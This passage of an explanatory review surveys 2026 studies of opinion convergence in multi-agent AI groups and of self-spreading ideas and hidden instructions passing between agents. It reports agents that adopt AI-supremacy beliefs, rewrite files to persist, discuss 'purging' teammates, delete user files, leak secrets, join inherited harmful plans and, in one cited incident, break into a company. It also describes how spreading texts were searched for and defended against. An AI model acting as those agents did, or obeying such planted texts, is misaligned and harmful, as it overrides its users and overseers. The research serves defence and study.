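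In 53 of the 108 group discussions, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side, and in 21 of those all 25 agents held the same extreme position. The agents began evenly balanced, so if they had averaged one another's opinions, they would have ended near the middle. Solo agents, by contrast, became more moderate on average. So a population can end up entirely on one side even if it starts with no shared opinion and no outsider promotes one.

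How the agents were connected made some difference. Groups lost the most variety when every agent read all the others, and the least when the agents were arranged in a ring and each read about six others, mostly its neighbours. The number of contacts cannot be the whole explanation, because groups divided into two loosely connected communities lost almost as much variety as fully connected ones, although their members also read only about six or seven others.

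Fadel and colleagues also tested three ways of slowing the loss. Private Anchor had each agent write a private reply and told it to rely on its own view in public. Role-Grounding Reasoning made each agent argue from the everyday concerns of its job. Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate removed names, merged near-duplicate arguments and brought back arguments for a side that had almost disappeared. It also presented the arguments in two orders, and changed an agent's position only if the agent moved the same way both times.

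The elaborate method worked best. None of its 108 discussions ended in complete agreement and only five ended with everyone on one side, compared with 21 and 32 without it. Yet the variance fell by half in 91 of them, usually about one round later than without the method. The other methods also delayed this fall at best. These gains are uncertain because the model that scored the agents' positions also helped to run two of the three methods. Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of the arguments, so the methods may have made agents more stubborn without making them more thoughtful.

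*More Is Not More* (2026) reports a similar loss. Giving models detailed personas increased the number of distinct opinion categories by 46% when each model answered alone, but by only 15% when five agents discussed the question for three rounds. Instructions to disagree worked no better than neutral ones.

### Narrowing without company

Part of the problem seems to lie in the models themselves. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The agents kept using new words, but what they wrote stayed close in meaning to where they began. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely. A single model talking to itself also drifted a little in meaning and then stopped drifting, so the narrowing doesn't seem to require a group. Kong and colleagues suspect that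 models tend to repeat whatever already dominates the text in front of them.

None of the thirteen remedies tested reliably widened the conversations. They included different instructions, larger groups, changes to the agents' memory and models with weaker safety training. Another was to raise the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Raising it from 0 to 2 made one model's vocabulary 36 times as large, but its conversations covered a much narrower range of meaning, and many of the sentences made little sense. Training a model to produce varied output made separate conversations differ more from one another, but only because each turned into a different kind of nonsense.

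Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, came to almost the opposite conclusion, attributing the loss of variety mainly to the way agents interact. Their groups of agents wrote research proposals on twenty topics, 1,000 for each kind of group. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a collection contains. Ten proposals would score 1 if they were identical and 10 if they were completely unrelated. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were rated slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

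Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to expertise combined with hierarchy. When agents playing senior researchers talked as equals, their proposals were more varied than the juniors'. In one such test, which scored each topic separately, the seniors scored about 3.1 for variety and the juniors about 2.2. Which group's proposals are more varied therefore depends on who defers to whom, and perhaps also on whether variety is measured within each topic or across all of them.

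The two explanations are compatible. In the experiment with solo agents, the models lost much of their variety when working alone and lost more when working with others. Chen and colleagues also found that one model, GPT-5.1, produced a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement they tried, which suggests that better organisation has limited benefit for some models.

### What happens in mixed groups

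Kong and colleagues tried thirteen remedies for narrowing. One was to combine models with different habits, which could help if models narrow partly because of their own habits. It did not reliably help, but they ran each version only three times per model, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

Chen and colleagues also ran groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the different kinds of group ranked in the same order as before. Mixing models therefore did not cancel the narrowing effect of authority. This ranking doesn't show whether a mixed group has more ideas than a group of copies organised in the same way.

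In one task in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote computer code and four others reviewed it over five rounds. The reviews cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some kinds of flaw, such as one that lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors, became more common in the code that the reviewers approved. Several models missed the same kinds of flaw.

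In another task, four agents assessed job applicants. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one agent to favour ethnic or gender stereotypes. The bias spread to the other three agents and remained after the researchers withdrew the instruction. In a third task, agents reviewed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and the gap between the best- and worst-treated research areas widened from round to round.

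Ganesh and colleagues repeated all three tasks with mixed groups and found the same problems, with no noticeable benefit from mixing. They also treat falling disagreement among reviewers as a sign of trouble. This is weaker evidence than the flaws that got through review and the bias that persisted, because reviewers ought to agree more if the code is getting better.

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studied how a preference for one style of reasoning spreads between agents that judge each other's answers. Each agent had five styles to choose from, such as working step by step or citing evidence. It wrote two answers in different styles, another agent picked the one it judged better, and the first agent became more likely to use the winning style. Liu measured one agent's influence on another by how far the second agent's mix of styles had moved after twenty rounds.

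Liu then put these influences into a square table, or matrix, with a 1 for each agent's influence on itself. Multiplying by this matrix again and again shows how a small preference would develop if the influences stayed constant. After enough steps the preference grows by nearly the same factor each time, and that factor is the matrix's spectral radius. If three agents all influence one another by the same amount g, then

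spectral radius = 1 + 2g

The radius is 1.4 when g is 0.2. Liu found a radius of 1.391 for three copies of DeepSeek and 1.296 for a group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude.

Liu treats a radius above 1 as the condition for a cascade, much as a reproduction number above 1 means a disease can spread. But, as Liu acknowledges, the 1s that stand for self-influence mean that any mutual influence pushes the radius above 1. Without them, the two figures fall to about 0.39 and 0.30, well below the level at which a disease would spread. When Liu replaced the judges with coin tosses, the radius was still about 1.19, and the coin tosses moved the agents' styles slightly more, on average, than the judges in the mixed group did. Much of the measured influence may therefore be noise.

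In this study, preferences died out among copies only when Liu arranged the copies in a chain, so that each agent judged just the next one. The influence that survives a chain is the product of the influence at each step. In one run this was 0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191, or about half of one percent, and the average over four runs was 1.3%. Liu expects chains to weaken a preference whatever models they contain. When the same copies all judged one another, their choices of style became slightly more uniform. The mixed group had a lower radius than the copies when everyone judged everyone, which is weak evidence that mixing slows the spread. However, in a single run with neutral instructions for every judge, the mixed group's radius rose to 1.498.

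| Study | What the mixed group did | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tieman and Markou | Voted on test questions without seeing each other's answers | Wrong answers by majority vote | About a tenth fewer in groups chosen for diversity |
| Chen and colleagues | Discussed and wrote research proposals | Range of ideas | Authority still narrowed the range |
| Kong and colleagues | Talked without a topic | Range of meaning | No reliable gain |
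| Ganesh and colleagues | Wrote code, assessed applicants and reviewed papers | Common blind spots and the spread of bias | The problems persisted |
| Liu | Judged each other's answers | Spread of reasoning styles | Usually a little weaker than among copies, but hard to separate from noise |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different things. Authority and mixing can both have real effects, and Liu mainly contrasts a chain with a fully connected group. The more serious disagreement is that variety helped in the voting study but not in the practical tasks. The voting models answered separately, while the others exchanged opinions for several rounds. Tieman and Markou also chose groups using a measured difference that predicts separate mistakes, whereas Ganesh and colleagues combined models from different families, which may already have had the same weaknesses. Either the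 exchange of opinions or the way the groups were chosen could explain the results, and no experiment here separates the two.

The studies also disagree about what variety is. A wide range of ideas helps someone planning research, but it gives little protection against a false claim unless some of the models would reject it. Five models might write very different leaflets about blood pressure that all warn readers against the same safe tablet.

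## Can an idea spread itself through a group of AI agents?

Agents that discuss a question can drift towards one opinion even if none of them is trying to persuade the others. With a self-propagating idea, however, the agents that adopt it also try to pass it on. To spread far, the idea has to persuade an agent, stay with that agent until it meets another, and still be persuasive in whatever form the agent passes it on.

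In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas can spread between AI agents through ordinary conversation. Earlier studies had shown that malicious text can spread between AI systems when software automatically copies every incoming message into a memory. In these experiments, an agent had to accept the idea and then choose to mention it to others. The researchers found their starting texts with an automated search that kept the ones that spread best, so the results show how far an idea can spread when someone has worked to make it spread, but not how often such ideas arise by accident.

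### Six agents on one project

In the first experiment, six agents had 30 turns each. Five worked on a coding project and could write files, message each other and keep notes in a memory file. The sixth, the first carrier, had the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. In one arrangement it could message all the others, and in the other it could message only one agent, which could message the rest.

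Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were harmless. The harmful ideas were that AI should dominate humans and that one country should dominate the world.

At the end, the researchers told the agents that their conversations were about to be erased and let them write down whatever mattered to them. A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause itself, for example by proposing ways to protect whales. Only a 3 counted as adoption, so the test for adoption was close to the standard for capture.

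When the first carrier could reach every other agent, the harmless ideas spread among agents running on almost every model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the carrier could reach only one agent, few agents adopted the idea, because that agent usually failed to pass it on. This suggests that when the carrier could reach everyone, much of the spread came from the carrier repeating the idea rather than from new adopters passing it on.

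Agents that adopted an idea often changed what they were doing. In one trial, Claude Haiku agents planned a project to translate whale calls and began writing code for it. Gemini agents that took up AI supremacy dropped their tasks and altered files so that the idea would persist. They rarely went further, and ran a command that probed the surrounding computer system in only one of 20 trials. But they fairly often discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that had not joined, which would have left nobody to object. Some of these discussions were between agents that had all started without the idea.

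### A chain of brief meetings

The second experiment tested whether an idea could survive being passed along a long chain of agents. Two agents met, and each had ten turns in which it could talk to the other. The researchers then erased the conversation, leaving only the files on each agent's computer. An agent that had adopted the idea then met a new agent, and the chain continued this way for up to ten hops in the tests of beliefs.

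If each carrier converts several others, the number of meetings soon becomes unmanageable. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore ran a fixed number of meetings at every hop and divided them among the latest converts. The share of meetings that produced a new carrier is an estimate of p, the chance that one meeting passes the idea on. If each carrier meets m newcomers, the reproduction number is

R = p × m

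On average, the idea spreads only if R is greater than 1, so each carrier must meet more than 1/p newcomers. Two meetings are enough if p is 55%, since 1/p is then about 1.8, but it takes six if p is 17%.

An idea can still die out by chance when R is above 1. If meetings are independent and p is 55%, an idea that starts with one agent will die out about 67% of the time with two meetings per carrier, and about 15% of the time with three. A few failed outbreaks would therefore be poor evidence that a group of agents is safe.

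The researchers counted a belief as adopted if a language model judged that the agent's files contained material the agent would probably pass on. They separately asked the agents questions that gave them an opening to express the belief, such as a request for advice on shutting down some AI agents. They counted an action as adopted if the agent had performed it and saved instructions to spread it.

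### What survives retelling

The texts from the coding project did surprisingly well in the chain, given that the search had not prepared them for it. Three of the six beliefs lasted ten hops. But the agents' answers to the questions showed only weak traces of those beliefs, which faded with each hop.

Some of the new texts the researchers developed for the chain kept their content, but many lost it and still spread. In two cases, the agents ended up passing on little more than the habit of passing something on. An appeal for AI rights became a general practice of treating the next agent as real, and an argument for American dominance became a remark that agents depend on the Linux computers they run on.

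Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for this. The agents merged the idea with the instructions they already had, and they restated it in their own words, usually in a form they were more likely to accept. Sperber argued that people do much the same. The agents in these chains were copies of one model, yet they still moved the message away from what its author wanted. Similar minds should preserve an idea only if it already suits them.

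Ideas kept their content much better when agents copied the text word for word. Each agent then had less room to soften it, and infection rates stayed roughly constant over the hops. Some agents still made changes, however. The researchers ran four texts for 20 hops, and all four survived. In a follow-up test, some altered versions of two of them spread better than the originals. Only the versions that converted agents had gone on to the next hop, so this was natural selection on a small scale. The set-up was artificial, because the researchers deleted all but one of each agent's files between hops to make the changes easier to trace.

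### Where an agent keeps an idea

Every agent in the chain had a file it could edit, and the software inserted the file's contents into its standing instructions each time the agent woke. This arrangement comes from OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. The agent saw any idea in this file as soon as it woke, but it had to open other files to see what they contained.

Where carriers stored the idea made a large difference when it asked agents to perform an action. Carriers with the idea in their instruction file passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with only 17% for those that stored it in another file. Most of the gap arose before any persuasion began. Carriers with the idea in another file failed on their own side in 68% of their meetings, for instance by never mentioning it, while those with it in their instruction file did so in 23%. When the carrier did its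 part, the success rates were closer, at roughly 55% for ideas stored in another file and 71% for those in the instruction file.

The agents chose where to store the idea, so those that put it outside the instruction file may have been less convinced by it. A belief can also spread from outside that file. Claude Haiku was reluctant to rewrite its instructions but spread the belief in AI welfare through separate documents.

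An idea can spread even among AI agents that cannot contact one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of assistants that each worked for a different person and had a private memory. The assistants were linked only by the documents their users exchanged. On average across 36 simulated groups, one document with hidden instructions reached 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

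The researchers found no measurable loss of the idea over 15 time steps among 1,473 infected agents that had stored it. But when infected agents wrote new documents, only 69% of those documents repeated the idea.

The documents also stored the idea outside the agents' own memories. In a simulation with 30 assistants, one document directly infected 14 of them over 41 time steps. Including the assistants that those 14 went on to infect, directly or through others, the document accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Erasing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have picked up the idea again from a document still in circulation.

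In the main experiments, these results depended on a service run by the attacker, which restored the full text whenever an assistant sent it a document. In a smaller test without that service, carriers left the idea out of 32% of their documents at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. As in the chain of meetings, an idea spread far only when it was copied accurately.

### Harmful ideas and resistant models

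Harmful beliefs also spread less well than harmless ones in the chain, and no harmful belief spread among Claude Haiku agents. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that four harmful actions spread among both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash agents: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly changing how a programming tool marked files, running an unknown program from the internet, and deleting a user's files. A fifth, leaking secrets, never spread among Haiku agents. Haiku's resistance evidently depended on recognising the harm, because it rejected open calls for AI supremacy but deleted people's files when it had an innocent-sounding reason.

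*Share-Borne AI Virus* also reports less spread when the aim was to weaken security, steal data or falsify records, though the size of the drop depended largely on the model. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna assistants that took up the aim fell from 38% to 27%, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro it fell only from 98% to 91%.

Newer or more capable models were usually harder to infect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain. Even when the researchers put the idea into a Sonnet agent's instructions, the agent removed it and warned the next agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant unless its instruction file was empty. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy on the coding project, was about as susceptible to the action texts as Haiku.

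It is hard to prove that a model is immune, because a failed search may have stopped too soon. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 109 trial runs to find a text that spread reliably among copies of GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's resistance delayed the attack but did not prevent it. Hardly anything worked for much of that search, and someone who had given up after 1,000 runs could easily have called Luna immune.

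One source was usually enough to persuade these agents, whereas people often want several. Excluding the first carriers, 286 assistants caught the idea in the larger simulations, and 90% of them caught it from the first infected document they read.

### Warnings as vaccination

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether changing the agents' circumstances would slow the action ideas. Agents with an empty instruction file and nothing to do were the most susceptible. Giving them a coding task slowed the spread, mainly because carriers continued with leftover work instead of passing the idea on. A distinctive personality did not help much. For example, an agent playing a pirate accepted the idea in pirate slang. Telling agents that they were on a network of agents made them much more suspicious, and the idea then spread far less.

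A one-paragraph warning worked best. It told agents that some ideas spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass the request on was a sign of one. Agents with this warning in their instructions became almost completely immune. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its own instructions.

The researchers then searched for texts that could overcome the warning. They tried more than 150 on Claude Haiku over 15 rounds, and none spread beyond the first hop. Occasionally an agent performed the action but refused to pass it on. The warning probably worked so well because an idea lasted in the chain only if it came with clear instructions to copy it, and those instructions made it easy to recognise. A more sophisticated attack might hide the instructions better. A plain false claim, such as the rumour about the blood-pressure tablet,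 has no such instructions, and an agent might repeat it because it seemed useful.

In a large population, a warning can protect even agents that have not received it, as a vaccine does. If a share v of agents is immune and agents meet at random, the reproduction number falls to

R × (1 − v)

and an idea stops spreading, on average, once v exceeds 1 − 1/R. If unwarned agents adopt the idea in 55% of meetings and each carrier meets five agents, R is 2.75. Warning about 64% of the agents would then be enough, and fewer if warned agents also cure the carriers they meet. A developer could of course put the paragraph into every copy of a model at almost no cost. The warning might, however, also make agents refuse legitimate requests to pass something on, such as a new safety rule.

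### From the laboratory to Moltbook

A post on a social network competes with many others for attention, unlike an idea passed along a chain of private conversations. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents using it at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of it, let six agents fill it with posts, and searched for a post that would spread.

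They found posts that convinced a first reader, but none that went on to convince a second. This held even for a harmless message and for readers with empty instruction files. Agents distrusted the posts they read, and those that adopted the idea mixed it with everything else they had seen, so their own posts were too vague to persuade anyone. The only attempt that partly worked used a program that overwrote the instruction file of any agent that ran it, which is closer to an ordinary computer virus than to a persuasive idea. The program passed from one agent to the next about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4.

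The researchers also looked for self-spreading ideas in posts from the real Moltbook up to March 2026. They removed a spam campaign that accounted for about half of the 1.4 million posts, then used keywords and a language model to narrow the rest to around 2,000 attempts to spread something, by about 400 authors. In nearly every case, one account or a few had written most of the related posts. One message that asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation looked successful until the researchers plotted who was posting and when. Seven accounts with almost identical timing had produced most of the traffic, and other agents stopped posting soon after those accounts did.

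The closest thing to an exception was "Crustafarianism", a mock religion for agents. Other accounts took it up and kept posting about it briefly after its main promoter slowed down. But it was also popular among people, who could have told their agents about it.

There have been many attempts, however. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts within 72 hours that contained hidden instructions for AI readers. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying instructions emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, although OpenAI saw no effect outside simulations. The Moltbook search relied on explicit phrases such as requests to repost, so it could have missed an idea that agents repeated without being asked. The search is fairly good evidence that no openly self-copying message spread widely there, but weak evidence about ideas that spread more subtly.

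### Would a mixed population resist better?

Papadopoulos and colleagues expect a belief's content to be harder to preserve among more varied agents. They did not test this with chains of different models, and every simulated group in *Share-Borne AI Virus* consisted of a single model. The closest evidence comes from testing the same text on different models separately.

That evidence suggests that which models a population uses would matter more than how many. Suppose carriers succeed in 55% of meetings and each meets three agents, so that R is 1.65. Replacing half of the agents with an immune model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reduce R to about 0.83, and the idea would usually die out. The protection would come from Sonnet's resistance rather than from variety, since a population made up entirely of Sonnet agents would be safer still. Mixing Haiku with Gemini 3 Flash might help very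 little, because action texts that the search developed on Haiku usually worked on Gemini too.

Models from different companies may also be susceptible to the same style of writing. Many of the successful texts, whatever their subject, mentioned consciousness, persistence and resonance, or sounded like science fiction. When the researchers asked six models to write such texts, all but Llama 3.3 often used this style, so its success in the search probably owed much to models' tendency to write that way. Removing the style made harmful beliefs spread less well on average, though some texts without it still spread. When the researchers artificially strengthened the internal pattern corresponding to this style in two open models, Gemma and Qwen, both contacted other agents much more often. The pattern may also have included ordinary encouragement to share, so this is only tentative evidence that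 the style itself causes spreading.

### Epidemic models and their numbers

Several 2026 papers use the mathematics of epidemics to predict how far an idea or attack would spread among agents. Their reproduction numbers aren't directly comparable, because the researchers measured different parts of the calculation and assumed the rest.

*AgentWorm* (2026) started from measured success rates for a self-spreading attack, which ranged from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. It multiplied these by five contacts per cycle to get reproduction numbers of 2.00 and 4.20. It also assumed that people or software would clean up 5% of infected agents in each cycle, after which they could catch the attack again. If a is the success rate, k the number of contacts and g the share cleaned up, the model predicts that in the long run

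infected share = 1 + ln(1 − g) / ln(1 + ka)

For Kimi, this gives an infected share of about 95%. But that result depends heavily on the number of contacts and the clean-up rate, which are both assumptions. With the same measured success rate and a clean-up rate of 50%, the infected share would be about 37%. If each agent also had only two contacts, the attack would die out.

The simulations with shared documents gave a more direct estimate, because the researchers could trace who had infected whom. In groups of 30, agents that caught the idea early infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. This number later fell below 1 as the simulations ran short of uninfected agents. The idea spread slowly and steadily, to about one new agent every two time steps, because agents could not catch it until someone gave them an infected document. Over half of the infected agents infected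 nobody, while a fifth of them caused 69% of the transmissions. Each model's early estimate is based on only 19 to 30 infected agents, and a single agent that infected 19 others accounts for much of Kimi K2.6's average of 2.1. The researchers measured the transmissions but scripted which documents people would exchange.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, modelled a false claim that agents can also reject or later correct. If every agent has k links,

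R = a × e × k

where a is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after meeting it, and e is the number of times a carrier exposes each contact before someone corrects the carrier. More links mean more spread. But if each carrier has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its contacts, extra links weaken each one, and R no longer depends on k.

Links also let agents check their answers against one another. In one example with 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, every agent needs 16 links for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If e is 0.12 and agents adopt two thirds of the false claims they meet, R is already 1.28 with 16 links, so no network in this example can both reach 90% accuracy and be safe from outbreaks. These values are illustrative and were not measured by Niu and colleagues.

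One experiment used six copies of Grok 4.3 and 36 made-up questions. As the number of links rose from two to four to five, the average number of agents that adopted the first carrier's false claim rose from 0.667 to 1.333 to 1.667. However, each agent saw how reliable its own source and the false report were, and always went with the more reliable one. The false report was more reliable in two cases out of six, which fixed the adoption rate at one third, so the averages are a third of two, four and five. They confirm that more links meant more exposure, but they don't measure how easily agents adopt false claims from one another.

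| Study | What the researchers measured | What they set or left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | The chance of passing an idea on in one meeting | How many agents a carrier would meet |
| *AgentWorm* | How often an attack succeeded | Five contacts per cycle and a 5% clean-up rate |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Transmissions within simulated groups | Who exchanged documents, and when |
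| Niu and colleagues | Adoptions as the number of links rose | The reliability figures that fixed the adoption rate |

None of these studies measured how often agents in real use interact or how quickly anyone cleans up infected ones, so a 55% success rate might lead to a large outbreak in one company and none in another.

The models also start with an agent that already carries the idea. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if an agent comes up with a harmful strategy by itself. Across 20 scenarios, agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of cases when they started afresh and in 40–95% when they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work. They were also more likely to continue such work than to obey a direct request for the same harm. An agent that would almost never invent a harmful plan may therefore still join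 one, so one agent's rare mistake could lead many others to join in. Twenty scenarios were too few to estimate how rare the first mistake is, and the study did not test whether the agents would pass the plan on.

Wu and colleagues started from a real incident in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to an outside investigation that they cite, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Wu and colleagues do not assume this was contagion, although it looks that way. The agents may have found the board through a hidden channel, or similar agents with similar tasks may each have found it independently, in which case their similarity would have brought them there before they exchanged any messages.

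## Would a shared mind be more fragile than a crowd of conformists?

Most of the AI agents in these experiments had separate memories, even when they read the same documents. Some writers have imagined much closer unions, in which billions of copies start from one mind or several people share the same memories. Nobody has built such a mind, so judging how fragile it would be means working through the designs and looking at the nearest real cases, which are simple brain-to-brain links and AI agents that share a memory.

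### Copies that keep starting again

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considered what might happen if computers could run emulations, software models that behave like particular human brains. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, run a copy for a short task, then delete that copy and start the next one from the same saved state. Most people would object to being deleted, but Shulman expected competition to favour emulations that didn't. Shulman called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members would sacrifice themselves for its aims.

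Copies that ran for a long time would have different experiences and might come to want different things. Shulman proposed replacing each one with a fresh copy after a short period of work, to prevent "ideological drift". The owner could also check the saved state thoroughly before copying it, by staging situations that tested its loyalty and inspecting its software. A government could then fill its army, police and civil service with billions of copies whose values it knew. Shulman thought it might use them to enforce a liberal constitution, or to make a totalitarian state permanent.

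These copies are an extreme case of homogeneity. They started from the same state, so their values match even if they never communicate.

### One memory, with one or several streams of attention

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, proposed joining people who began with separate minds. A bundle of 200–250 million nerve fibres connects the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut it, each half has its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Sotala and Valpola reasoned that connecting two brains through millions of fibres would do the reverse, producing one mind with the knowledge of both people but a single stream of attention.

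They preferred an indirect link. Each person would first get an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain, and the exocortices would then be connected. A brain and its exocortex would probably need months or years to adapt to each other's signals. After that, an exocortex might support several streams of attention at once, all drawing on one memory. An economist joined to a physicist could notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about.

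### How far brain links have got

In the best-known experiment, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (*BrainNet*, 2019) linked people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two Senders could see whether a falling block needed turning, but the Receiver, who had to decide, could not. Each Sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two flashing lights, and a computer identified the light from electrical activity at the Sender's scalp. A magnetic pulse to the back of the Receiver's head then made the Receiver see a flash of light for yes and nothing for no. Five groups chose correctly in 81% of trials on average, compared with 50% expected by chance.

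Each BrainNet message carried a single bit, and the researchers left eight seconds between pulses for safety. A 2026 review, *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, still credits BrainNet with starting a new stage of cooperation between brains.

Newer work has improved one end of the link. *Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch* describes a person with severe loss of movement and feeling in the arms who used a brain implant to control other people's hands. While blindfolded, this person correctly identified whether an object was hard or soft 64% of the time through one partner's hand. The person and another partner successfully poured from a bottle in 94% of attempts. The commands went to the partners' muscles, and in one case the spinal cord, but not to their brains.

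Computers can also roughly reconstruct a scene that someone is imagining. But there is still no way to transfer that scene into another brain (Bentley, 2026, *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?*).

More connections might not be enough. In *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, Serruya (2026) argues that extra channels do not change the speed or organisation of the brain they connect to. Serruya wants to build an external module, or exocortex, that does some of the brain's computing, mainly for people who have lost tissue to a stroke. One experiment, so far only proposed, would connect two or more epilepsy patients, who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, to the same laboratory-grown neural tissue. That would be a small first step towards a shared exocortex.

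In *Merging Minds* (2023), Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues classify technologies that connect minds by how directly they act on the brain and in how many directions information flows. They suggest that today's tools connect minds without merging them. BrainNet's Receivers, for example, got advice from two other people but still had to decide whether to take it.

### What a reset would remove

Suppose one of Shulman's copies works in a pharmacy, where it hears and believes the rumour that the blood-pressure tablet ruins the kidneys. At the end of the shift, the owner deletes this copy and starts a fresh one that has never heard the rumour.

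How well this works depends on how long each copy runs. Let T be its working life in hours and a the average number of times per hour that it meets a version of the rumour that would convince it. If the copies start work at different times and meet the rumour independently, then at any moment

share who believe it = 1 − (1 − e^(−aT)) / (aT)

If a copy meets a convincing version once every ten hours on average, a is 0.1. With a working life of one hour, about 5% of the copies believe the rumour at any moment. The share rises to 37% with a working life of ten hours and 90% with 100 hours.

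Resetting also interrupts the spread of an idea. If a believer would convert one colleague every two hours on average but is reset after an hour, it will usually be reset before it converts anyone.

However, a reset restores the saved state exactly, including whatever made the copy easy to persuade. A leaflet that convinced the morning's copy will also convince the afternoon's copy if it is still on the counter. If every copy receives the leaflet in the same minute, all of them will believe it until the next reset. Resetting therefore works well against contagion between copies but poorly against common-mode failure, in which a shared weakness makes them all fail at once. This is an inference from the design, because Shulman was concerned with changing values and did not discuss rumours.

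A rumour could also outlast the copies that believed it, because a copy has to leave notes so that its successor can continue its work. Ideas stored in documents have already survived in simulations with AI agents.

The rumour would do the most harm if it got into the saved state. Shulman expected owners to update that state, for example by saving a new one once a copy had learned what it needed for a job. They might also try different kinds of education on thousands of copies and build the next generation from the best performers. If the best performer believed the rumour, every later copy would start out believing it, and each reset would bring the belief back. Loyalty tests would probably miss this, because a pharmacist can be loyal and still be wrong about a tablet.

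Testing identical copies has one great advantage, because whatever the owner learns about one is true of them all. But a thief could use a stolen copy to search for a message that works on every other copy. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds.

### How a rumour could win inside a joined brain

In Sotala and Valpola's design, a false idea would have to spread between parts of one mind. They base their account on biased competition, a theory of how the brain selects what to attend to. Each area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, receives its own input, which can often be interpreted in several ways. Signals from other areas favour one interpretation over the rest, and the one with the most support wins. Because the areas influence one another, they tend to settle on the same object or event.

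An exocortex could take part in this process if it had enough connections with the brain for either to change which idea prevails in the other. Those connections would make the two one mind, but they would also let a false idea pass between them. Suppose one area's own input supports "the tablet is safe" with a strength of 3, and every connected area that favours the rumour adds 1 to the other side. Two such areas are not enough to change which side it supports, but four outweigh the evidence, and the area then starts to support the rumour elsewhere. The rumour can spread from area to area in this way, much as a riot spreads from person to person in Granovetter's model.

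The same process would keep out weak ideas. According to Sotala and Valpola, a signal too faint to affect neighbouring areas never reaches awareness, and one that activates only some of them is soon forgotten. Only signals that activate the whole cortex enter long-term memory. A rumour with little support would therefore fade, much as a rare idea does among conformists. But if the mind came to believe the rumour, the evidence against it might fade in the same way, leaving no memory of any reason to doubt it.

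Applying the theory to beliefs is speculative. Simulations based on it have reproduced features of attention, such as searching for an object in a scene. People can also remember arguments against things they believe. A mind with several streams of attention might also avoid the problem, since one stream could focus on the rumour while another focused on the evidence. The streams would still share one memory, so a false entry could mislead any stream that retrieved it.

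### The flawed recruit

Sotala and Valpola also considered deliberate attacks, in a section on what they call memetic hazards. An enemy might create a flawed mind specifically to join a particular group. The flaw could be a hidden difference in goals, false information, or a defect that disrupted the joining itself. They argue that before joining, each side would have to believe that the other was honest and not mistaken.

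A sincere recruit would probably be the hardest to catch. If an enemy built a mind that remembered the tablet ruining its kidneys, that mind would pass any test of honesty. A stranger who told the same story in the conformist town would still have to persuade people, whereas the members of a joined mind might remember the illness as their own.

Sotala and Valpola note that enemies may be able to extract everything a captured mind knows. If each member can access the group's whole memory, an enemy who captures one member could learn all the group's secrets, including where it is easiest to mislead.

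A cautious group could turn recruits away, but it might fall behind groups that accepted them. Sotala and Valpola compare joined minds to bacteria, which readily take up one another's genes, and suggest that such minds may absorb any memory that could conceivably be useful. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, expects hacking and coercion to be as serious for linked brains as they are for computers, and argues that people would need some control over how receptive they are.

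### Entry and speed compared with the conformist town

Most new rumours fail to spread in the conformist town because people copy the majority. A common memory has no such protection unless its designers build it in.

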